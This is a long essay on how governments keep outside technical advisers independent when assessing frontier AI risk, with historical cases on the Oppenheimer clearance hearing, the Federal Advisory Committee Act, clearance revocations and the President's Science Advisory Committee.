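# Keeping outside technical advisers independent when governments assess frontier AI risk

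## What independence means for a technical adviser, and who now advises on frontier AI

Governments have long sought technical advice from outside advisers, experts who are not regular government officials, on subjects from nuclear weapons to vaccines. Since about 2023, several governments have wanted such advice on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence when they are built. Officials need to know whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether its safeguards work, and how far to trust the developer's claims about both.

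Beckler's *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising* (1991) lists four circumstances in which officials should seek outside advice: the question exceeds their staff's expertise, it matters enough to deserve an independent assessment, public confidence depends on one, or the only people who understand the subject are those working at its cutting edge. All four apply to frontier AI. A government that cannot run or criticise tests of a model has to rely on the developer's published scores, which are not conclusive because they depend on the testers' skill and choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how small changes in a prompt can change a result, and how testers can miss a model's capabilities if they give it less computing time or poorer tools than later users will.

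According to Ziosi and colleagues, only a handful of well-resourced organisations have the expertise and computing infrastructure for rigorous outside evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve such research groups. He found the same people on several boards, funding from effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that funds much work on catastrophic risks from AI), and staff who had worked at AI developers. One chief executive, Page Hedley of Guidelight, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman is an unfriendly critic who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, and a former job at OpenAI does not show that anybody's findings are wrong. The job may well be where the person gained the relevant knowledge, since the experience needed to judge a frontier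 model comes largely from the developers.

### Four parts of independence

An adviser can be independent in some ways and not in others. Ziosi and colleagues report a finding by Raji and colleagues that many early AI audits called "external" were hybrids, in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of a bad result. Each of these powers affects a different part of the assessor's independence.

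Appointment covers who picks the advisers and who can remove them. Money covers who pays them, and whether the payment or its renewal depends on what they find. Access covers what they may see and test and whom they may question, including models, documents and staff. Publication covers who controls what the public reads, including any redaction right, which lets a company or government remove information from a report before it is published.

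An adviser can be more independent in some respects than in others. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024) draws a similar distinction between the legal, organisational and economic autonomy of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of about 30 scientists and executives. The US president appoints the members, the White House science office manages the council, and the president's science adviser chairs or co-chairs it. But the members debate their recommendations largely in private, which gives them more freedom than these formal arrangements suggest.

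Advisers on frontier AI depend unusually heavily on developers for access. An adviser on vaccines can read published trials, but an adviser on frontier AI needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. That access may also be partial. Studies that Ziosi and colleagues review suggest that testers who see only a model's outputs detect too few of its risks, and that reliable judgement may require access to training data or the model's internal workings. Developers respond that such access exposes them to theft and leaks, a reasonable worry that also serves their interests. Because an evaluator will need access again for the next model, the developer has leverage over it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the forum's own independence rules do not address evaluators who soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

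### Five pressures

Advisers lose independence under five main pressures. The first is security clearance. A government that withdraws it can leave advisers in post but unable to see classified information. The second, funding dependence, works more slowly. A body that needs next year's money from the people it judges has a reason to avoid displeasing them. The third is capture, in which overseers drift towards the interests or outlook of those they oversee. This can happen even with every formal protection in place. Fourth, officials can punish dissent by dismissing an adviser or quietly declining to reappoint one. Fifth, a government can abolish the whole advisory body.

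The Trump administration has terminated more than 100 advisory panels to science agencies, according to a *Nature* analysis that appeared in Scientific American in April 2026 as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The Department of Health and Human Services closed 77 panels in 2025, compared with two in fiscal year 2024, and NASA lost six of its eleven. Bloomberg Government's *Trump axes expert panels at historic clip defying agency advice* reports that the whole government has closed an average of 39 committees and created 47 each year since 1997. The White House called the panels redundant, and even critics of the cuts agreed that some committees outlive their purpose, so a closure is not in itself evidence of retaliation. However, few of the closed panels were replaced, which is harder to explain as the removal of outdated committees.

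### Two accounts of capture

The economic account of capture goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Because the state has a power to coerce that no firm has, an industry may want it to provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, act against substitute products, or help fix prices. The few firms that stand to gain have a lot at stake, while voters need a lot of effort to inform themselves and act on any single issue. Stigler concluded that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

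One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. His regression showed that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farms had more trucks relative to their labour force, where the average rail haul was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where a larger share of roads had a high-quality surface. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The limits therefore reflected both the influence of organised interests and public concern for the roads.

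Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it has become associated with the idea. Some readers reject its thesis outright. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary argued that regulations come about in many ways, that it almost always matters whether regulators believe a rule will do good, and that scholars should study where those beliefs come from.

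James Kwak, a law professor, had already proposed an answer. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before 2008, when bribery and the hope of jobs in the industry seemed to explain too little. Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken understandings of the world. It leads regulators to lean towards the views of people they see as their own kind, people they think have higher status, and people in their social networks. In one experiment Kwak cites, players offered more money to people whom the organisers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak also describes a visit to a bank by the new consumer protection bureau in 2010, when a bank executive introduced himself to a stranger he took for one of the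 bureau's staff. The stranger replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regular regulator.

The experiments establish the psychology behind cultural capture, but they cannot show that it decided any particular rule. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it did. Kwak makes the same concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because regulatory decisions have too many causes and there is hardly any data on regulators' social lives. Kwak argues that cultural capture should still be taken seriously because rules against bribery do nothing about it.

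That applies quite strongly to AI evaluation, where testers and developers often share training, friends and former employers. But a shared outlook doesn't necessarily make them complacent about risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risk from AI very seriously. Evaluators with that background might be too easy on companies whose staff they know, or too ready to find danger. A conflict-of-interest form, which asks about financial, professional and personal ties, would not reliably reveal either tendency.

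### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The main American law on outside advice is the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972). The U.S. Congress passed it because advisory committees had multiplied and a Senate report had warned that, without public scrutiny, they could expose officials to hidden private influence. The act set common rules for any committee that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) count 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023.

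The Act requires advisory committees to have a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and safeguards against improper influence by the appointing authority or any special interest. Committees must announce their meetings, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes, and let anyone inspect their papers. When a presidential committee makes public recommendations, the president or a delegate has a year to tell Congress how the government will act on them or why it won't.

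Other provisions give the government close control over the committees. A federal official must approve and attend each meeting, and may adjourn it. An official must also approve the agenda, except for presidential committees. A committee expires after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets another term. Of the four parts, the Act protects publication substantially and appointment to some extent, but lets the agency decide on money and access.

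The Act has wide exemptions. It does not cover committees that serve the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. Under a 2010 amendment, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the Director of National Intelligence can also exempt a committee of that office by determining that national security prevents it from complying. The Act also excludes committees made up entirely of federal officials, groups whose members give advice individually, and subcommittees that report only to a parent committee. Panels of the National Academy of Sciences have separate rules, which are stricter in one respect because an agency may not use a panel's advice if any agency managed or controlled the panel. Even a committee under the full Act can close a meeting if an agency head gives written reasons that fit the legal grounds. All 46 meetings that PCAST scheduled under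 President Obama had a closed portion, according to *Public advocates, private advisors*.

Courts do enforce the law on government advisory groups. In April 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers to review climate science, all of whom dispute the scientific consensus on climate change. He did not announce the group or open its discussions to the public. Two advocacy organisations sued, and Scientific American reports that a court ruled in their favour in January 2026, months after the group's report came out.

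### Whether independence costs influence

On one view, officials stop listening to advisers who speak openly and keep their distance. Beckler argued that an adviser who accepts a confidential role cannot "go public" without consent while still serving. An adviser who objects can resign and then speak. Decision-makers will stop asking for advice if they expect their advisers to use confidential information against them in public. Beckler also observed that the White House science committee of the 1950s and 1960s did its best work when the president listened to its chairmen.

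But Beckler's essay also warns that officials who choose a panel for its leanings, or word a question to get the answer they want, may find that others discount both the advice and the officials who asked for it. *Public advocates, private advisors* distinguishes instrumental advice, which helps a government decide, from symbolic advice, which lends prestige to a decision. Close official control can suit symbolic advice, but it undermines instrumental advice because a government that dictates the finding learns nothing from it. The energy department's climate group had a cabinet secretary's full attention and still produced a report that the department's own reviewers called "misleading".

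Work by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, complicates both positions. *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientists who advise American regulatory agencies, argues that advisers and officials negotiate the line between science and policy as they go. If that is right, no adviser, on AI or anything else, can really deal only in facts and stay clear of politics, and some closeness to officials comes with the job. But judgement then enters the advice at every step, so it matters more who chose the adviser. Beckler's bargain looks weakest on publication. Confidentiality while officials deliberate is compatible with independence, but a permanent veto over publishing the findings is much harder to defend, because outsiders then cannot tell frank advice from obedient advice.

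### Who advises whom at the end of 2026

State institutes carry out governments' own testing of frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with their developers' consent. The United States has CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Because both institutes employ their own experts, neither is strictly an outside adviser, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not govern the American centre's staff work.

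Nonprofit evaluators form a second group. They are external evaluators, meaning they test or review a company's systems without belonging to the company, and governments mostly learn from what they publish. METR, among the best known, is funded by donations and works inside AI companies. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work amid doubts about the field's science and independence. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling on every frontier developer to take in outside evaluators. The signatories ask that these evaluators keep full editorial control, that no frontier company own or govern them, and that no payment depend on their findings. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether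 Anthropic's version of the arrangement will amount to meaningful oversight.

Expert panels advise on policy and rarely test anything. Examples include PCAST and the Energy Department's new science committee, which was asked at its first meeting, in March 2026, to study priorities for spending on AI. Internationally, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence by experts from many countries.

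On 4 October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a different kind of body, the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). If its members are all federal officials, the 1972 Act does not apply to it. If Clayton's office convened a panel of outside experts to help, he could exempt that panel from the Act on national security grounds.

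## The Oppenheimer case: security clearance and the hydrogen bomb advisers

A panel of outside experts serving the Director of National Intelligence would probably need security clearances to see classified information. The best-known American adviser to lose a clearance is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Less than five years later, the government ruled that he could no longer see classified information. Historians still disagree about how much his advice contributed to the ruling, and American courts are still working out whether anyone can challenge such a decision.

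### The General Advisory Committee

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the U.S. nuclear programme under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a General Advisory Committee of nine outsiders to advise the Commission on "scientific and technical matters". The president appointed the advisers for staggered six-year terms, and they chose their own chairman. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Act gave the advisers no such protection.

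Members received $50 for each day of meetings, plus expenses. They all had other jobs, so the fee gave the Commission little leverage over them. In 1949 the committee included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, both Nobel laureates. At least six of the original nine members had worked closely with Los Alamos during the war. Three of the 1949 members led institutions that did research for the government: James Conant was president of Harvard, Lee DuBridge was president of the California Institute of Technology, and Oliver Buckley was head of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Congress exempted members from some criminal conflict-of-interest laws, but they still could not take outside payment in connection with a matter that directly involved the Commission.

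The committee saw some of the most closely held secrets in the country but chose to receive nearly all of them through the Commission. Its only staff member was a part-time secretary. When members wanted to question a laboratory director or a contractor, they asked the Commission to arrange the meeting. The Commission also decided who else could read their reports, most of which were highly classified. The members thought their advice would be useful only if the Commission understood and accepted it, which is close to the bargain Beckler later described. By 1952 they acknowledged that the arrangement had often left them remote from the decisions, and that they had perhaps taken up some technical problems too late.

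Access also depended on each member's clearance. The 1946 Act relied on the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Oppenheimer's file was thick because many of his friends and relatives had been communists in the 1930s. The Commission reviewed it in 1947 and cleared him.

### The October 1949 report

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted the United States to respond with an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would draw most of its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei. The Commission asked its advisers whether to begin such an effort. Eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The chemist Glenn Seaborg was absent, but had written to Oppenheimer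 that he had been unable to conclude that the country should hold back.

The General Advisory Committee's report (1949) largely separates the technical argument from the moral one. In the design of the time, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the bomb would almost certainly need some tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that fuses more easily. Making tritium uses reactor neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for fission bombs. Nobody knew whether the fission bomb would ignite the mixture, and the committee saw no way to find out without a full test, and perhaps many.

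The committee thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It said that once a design could ignite, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion larger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. The committee estimated that the bomb would be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and would damage an area of hundreds of square miles. It was uncertain whether the bomb would be cheaper than fission bombs for the area destroyed.

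After making these estimates, the members based their recommendation largely on moral grounds. All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they split over how binding an American promise not to build the weapon should be, and explained their positions in two annexes. Six of them, including Conant and Oppenheimer, signed the majority annex. They wrote that the danger to mankind "wholly outweigh[ed]" any military advantage, that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and that it should never be produced. They also argued on strategic grounds that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its stock of atomic bombs.

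Fermi and Rabi used harsher language than the majority but asked for a weaker commitment. Their annex called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and Oppenheimer later remarked that the majority annex was "not quite so ethical and fundamental". Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon, and they would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet reply. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because instruments could probably detect a foreign test.

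The Act limited the committee to scientific and technical matters, so one objection to the report is that it should not have discussed genocide. But the Commission had asked whether to start a programme, which is a policy question, and the committee kept its moral views separate so that readers could set them aside. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The same report urged the Commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

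### Truman's decision and the Teller-Ulam design

Three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme. President Truman then took advice from his secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy describing the scale of destruction the bomb would cause. Truman's short announcement did not describe it, and almost all of their report stayed secret until 1974.

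The technical doubts were well founded. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that the existing design would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed, and further work suggested that it would probably fizzle even with the extra tritium. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, which was to put the fusion fuel in a separate part of the bomb and use radiation from the fission explosion to compress it before it ignited. Compressed fuel burns much faster, which removed the main obstacle. The advisory committee's members backed the new design at a meeting in Princeton that June, and the United States tested a device of this type at Enewetak atoll in November 1952.

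Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", whereas the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". His defenders take this as evidence that the 1949 advice rested on honest technical judgement. It also poses a problem for them, because the bomb he supported in 1951 was no less destructive than the one he had said should never exist. He may have accepted that Truman had settled the matter, or the moral objection may have mattered less to him than the annex suggests. Both explanations are more ordinary than his enemies' claim that he had held the programme back to help Moscow.

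### From suspension to hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee when his term ended in 1952, but he remained a consultant to the Commission and kept his clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the senior staff member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Most of Borden's evidence was old. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while they investigated the allegation.

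Strauss, whom Eisenhower had made chairman of the Commission, gave Oppenheimer the news on 21 December and offered to let him resign quietly. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve. Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, then set out the charges in a letter. Nearly all concerned communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before 1946. The last charge was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

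A three-man board heard the case in Washington from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the army, chaired it, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. The hearing was formally an inquiry rather than a trial, but the Commission hired an experienced prosecutor, Roger Robb, to conduct it. Before it opened, the board spent about a week reading FBI files with Robb's help. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance, so he could not read many of the documents and sometimes had to leave the room. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and passing reports to Strauss, including some on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

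Robb did the most damage with an episode from 1943. Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley, had told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but did not report the conversation for months. He then told security officers that an intermediary had approached three scientists, and he withheld Chevalier's name until his military superior ordered him to give it. Under questioning in 1954, he admitted that he had invented the story about three scientists and said he had done so because he was an idiot.

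Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer with public matters in other hands. Most of Oppenheimer's former colleagues on the advisory committee defended him. Rabi could not see why the government had started the proceeding, since Oppenheimer was only a consultant: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

### The votes

On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, although all three members found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets. Gray and Morgan voted against him because they thought he had shown a serious disregard for the security system, was open to influence from others, and had been less than candid in parts of his testimony. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to make his future role in defence work doubtful. They complained that he had failed to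 support the programme with enthusiasm after Truman's decision and that his known opposition had slowed the start of a concerted effort, but they did not conclude that he had sabotaged it.

Evans dissented. He pointed out that the Commission already had most of the same information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer was less of a risk now than he had been then.

When Nichols sent the case to the commissioners, he played down the hydrogen bomb and put more weight on the falsehoods. On 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's consultancy was due to end, the Commission voted four to one against him, citing "fundamental defects" in his character and associations with communists that went beyond what prudence allowed. It said that his opinions on the hydrogen bomb had played no part in its decision. Henry Smyth, the dissenter, found no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had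 ever disclosed a secret.

Oppenheimer's advice was openly held against him in the charges and before the board, but officially played no part in the final ruling. That official position is hard to accept, because most of the facts about his past had been in the files for years while he kept his access. Since 1947, he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, quarrelled with Strauss over this and other policies, and become the leading voice on one side of a dispute about nuclear strategy. The government had also adopted a stricter test of who could be trusted, which explains part of the change in outcome.

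### The case for and against the ruling

The ruling can be defended on grounds unrelated to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of a foreign power. He had stayed friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953, while still holding a clearance. Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450, issued in April 1953, required an employee's service to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a standard that resolves doubts in the government's favour. A new applicant with the same record might well have been refused clearance. Later research has strengthened the case. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, who studied Soviet archives, concluded that Oppenheimer had been a secret member of the Communist Party until about 1942, which he always denied. They also concluded that he was not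 a spy.

However, no one showed that a secret had leaked through Oppenheimer in more than ten years of access. The process was also badly skewed, since the government's side had the files, as well as reports of his side's private conversations. Strauss oversaw the case and voted on it after years of feuding with Oppenheimer. If officials no longer trusted Oppenheimer's judgement, they could have stopped consulting him, as Rabi suggested.

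In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the ruling. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and, as Reuters reported in *Biden admin* (2022), that it had acted out of political motives. She did not try to decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance. The committee he had chaired no longer existed, because Congress had repealed its legal basis in 1977 (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2036*).

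### What the courts may review

Oppenheimer never took his case to court. Someone in his position who sued today would face *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a Supreme Court ruling about a labourer at a submarine base. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Navy refused Thomas Egan a clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

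The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the Board could not examine whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance. The Board could check only matters such as whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and followed the required procedures, and whether Egan could have moved to other work. The justices reasoned that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that deciding whether to grant one means predicting a person's behaviour, which officials experienced in protecting secrets are better placed to do. They also reasoned that the "clearly consistent" test, which goes back to Eisenhower's order, means that officials should err on the side of refusal, whereas the Board would have made the government prove its case on the balance of the evidence. Courts usually presume that they may review what agencies do, but the justices wrote that this presumption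 "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security", in a passage quoted by Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the Court decided the case on the narrow question of what Congress had meant in a statute. But the opinion also discussed the president's constitutional powers, and officials have since cited it to claim broad and even unchecked authority. Egan's lawyers had not argued that the Navy was punishing him for his speech. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed employee of the Central Intelligence Agency to bring constitutional claims, which suggested that national security does not prevent everyone from going to court.

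Lower courts have not settled how the two rulings fit together. The Yale Law Journal essay *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* found that the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these disputes, had never entertained a constitutional challenge to an individual clearance decision, though several of its judges seemed open to one. In April 2026 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled against an employee but held that *Egan* limits what judges may review without removing their jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

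Outside advisers have less protection than Egan had. A part-time adviser usually has no federal job, and so no dismissal to appeal to the Board. The cleared scientists of JASON, a group that studies defence problems, are in roughly this position, as are any outsiders who help with classified testing of AI models. A constitutional claim may be the only one available to them.

### The revocations of 2025

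Until recently such claims were rare, partly because agencies normally decide on clearances one person at a time and give reasons. In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people. The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents national security whistleblowers, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the stated reason, which was that access for the 15 people was "no longer in the national interest".

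Most of the people on that list were politicians, former officials or lawyers. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 came closer to punishing technical advice. It revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who led the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 and publicly contradicted Trump's claims that the election was rigged. It also put pressure on Krebs's employer at the time, the security company SentinelOne, by suspending clearances held by people there pending a review. In August the administration revoked the clearances of another 37 current and former officials.

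Zaid sued in May 2025, and on 23 December Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce the March order against him. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) reports that Ali called the case one of "retribution" against a lawyer for representing people who complained about the government. He found that Zaid was likely to win on free speech and due process, in part because nobody had made the usual individual assessment. The Justice Department relied on *Egan* in its appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*. The injunction protects only Zaid, and agencies can still review his clearance again through their normal procedures.

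An adviser might find it harder to win than Zaid did, because Zaid was speaking for clients against the government, whereas an adviser's advice is work done for the agency. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If courts applied that rule to outside advisers, someone in Oppenheimer's position would have less protection for criticising a weapon in a confidential report than for criticising it in a newspaper.

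The appeals court in Washington heard Zaid's case on 14 May 2026, together with appeals over orders against four law firms. Those orders threatened the firms' access to government buildings, their clients' government contracts and their lawyers' clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. Four district judges had struck down the orders. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that Paul Clement, representing the firms, argued that Trump had bypassed the 13-step analysis the executive branch normally uses for clearances. Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the judges that his client had received no notice, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime. Oppenheimer's hearing was flawed, but he did receive written charges and had nearly four weeks to answer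 them.

The government's lawyer argued that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was the person's race or religion, or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (summarised in Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks of the argument. James Pearce, a lawyer at the Washington Litigation Group who briefed reporters afterwards, thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of a win, so the firms could defeat the rest of the orders and still lose their access to classified information.

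## The President's Science Advisory Committee and the Office of Technology Assessment: two bodies abolished

The committee Oppenheimer had once chaired continued after the Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance, but governments have also closed whole advisory bodies. In 1973 President Nixon finished dismantling the White House science office and the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), after several of the committee's current and former members criticised his programmes in public. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had studied technical questions for congressional committees for more than two decades. Both closures have a reputation as punishment for unwelcome advice, but the evidence for this is mixed in both cases.

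### Direct access after Sputnik

PSAC grew out of a smaller committee that President Truman set up in 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization. According to Rigden's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007), Truman never asked it for advice, and its members came close to resigning together. Eisenhower made little more use of it until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Eleven days later he met the committee and its chairman, I. I. Rabi, who had defended Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing. Rabi told him that many policy questions that reached a president had a scientific side, and urged him to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a committee to back the adviser up. Eisenhower agreed to both, made Killian the adviser, and by December had moved the committee into the White House.

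The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel described the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a book that urged more government advisers to speak out in public. PSAC had eighteen scientists and engineers, who served staggered four-year terms and met two days a month. Several hundred others sat on its specialist panels. The president's science adviser chaired the committee and, from 1962, also ran the Office of Science and Technology, which had a dozen or so scientists on its staff. The committee was most useful to a president as a check on the departments, which tended to recommend their own projects. It reported in confidence, and the White House decided what to publish.

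PSAC's work on nuclear testing shows how direct access to the president changed the advice he received. When Eisenhower asked about a test ban in 1955, he heard only from opponents, including Lewis Strauss and Edward Teller. After Sputnik, Killian appointed a panel under physicist Hans Bethe to examine whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two countries' weapons compared, and how a ban would affect the American weapons laboratories. PSAC then recommended, with one member dissenting, that the country should in principle stop testing. Its leading members told Eisenhower that American weapons were better than Soviet ones and that a ban would preserve the lead. Eisenhower did not get a treaty, partly because the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but Kennedy signed a limited test ban treaty in 1963.

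Guyford Stever later took over much of the science office's work. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) quotes a history that credits the White House scientists with the first proposals for an arms control agency and with improvements to missiles, early warning and photographic reconnaissance. Primack and von Hippel chose PSAC's report on the long-term hazards of pesticides as their example of the advisory system at its best.

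### Missile defence

By the mid-1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an anti-ballistic missile system to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Most of the president's scientists opposed it, as they had since Eisenhower turned down an earlier version after consulting PSAC. They argued that an attacker could get through by adding warheads and decoys, and that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, invited every past and present science adviser and Pentagon research director to meet President Johnson. All except John Foster, the serving research director, advised against building the system.

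Johnson went ahead with a "light" version, officially meant to stop Chinese missiles. When McNamara announced it, he named seven of the scientists as opponents of a heavier system meant to stop Soviet missiles. He did not mention that six of the seven had also opposed the light system, as Primack and von Hippel point out.

Some advisers who had lost the argument inside the government then made their case in public. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, published the case against missile defence in *Scientific American*. The Defense Department had cleared the article after some pressure from the two men. Garwin later described it in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. Officials therefore had some reason to complain that advisers were using confidential work against the government that had asked for it.

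Nixon announced a modified missile defense system, Safeguard, on 14 March 1969. The Pentagon gave senators a list of outside scientists it had consulted, which included PSAC, but admitted under questioning that it had consulted PSAC three days after the announcement. Nearly all of PSAC's members thought the system senseless, according to Primack and von Hippel, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to give qualified support to a very limited deployment.

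David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, also told the senators that he had talked to Wolfgang Panofsky, a former chairman of PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later Panofsky testified that the two men had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the decision was unwise.

In 1970 Foster told the same senators that a committee of scientists, some of them opponents of Safeguard, had reported that the equipment would do what the department wanted. Two members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to say that they had reached no such conclusion, and both testified against the system. The Pentagon released the report a month later. The committee's members believed engineers could design a more cost-effective defence of American missile bases, and they had not agreed on whether Safeguard would protect the population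 against a Chinese attack.

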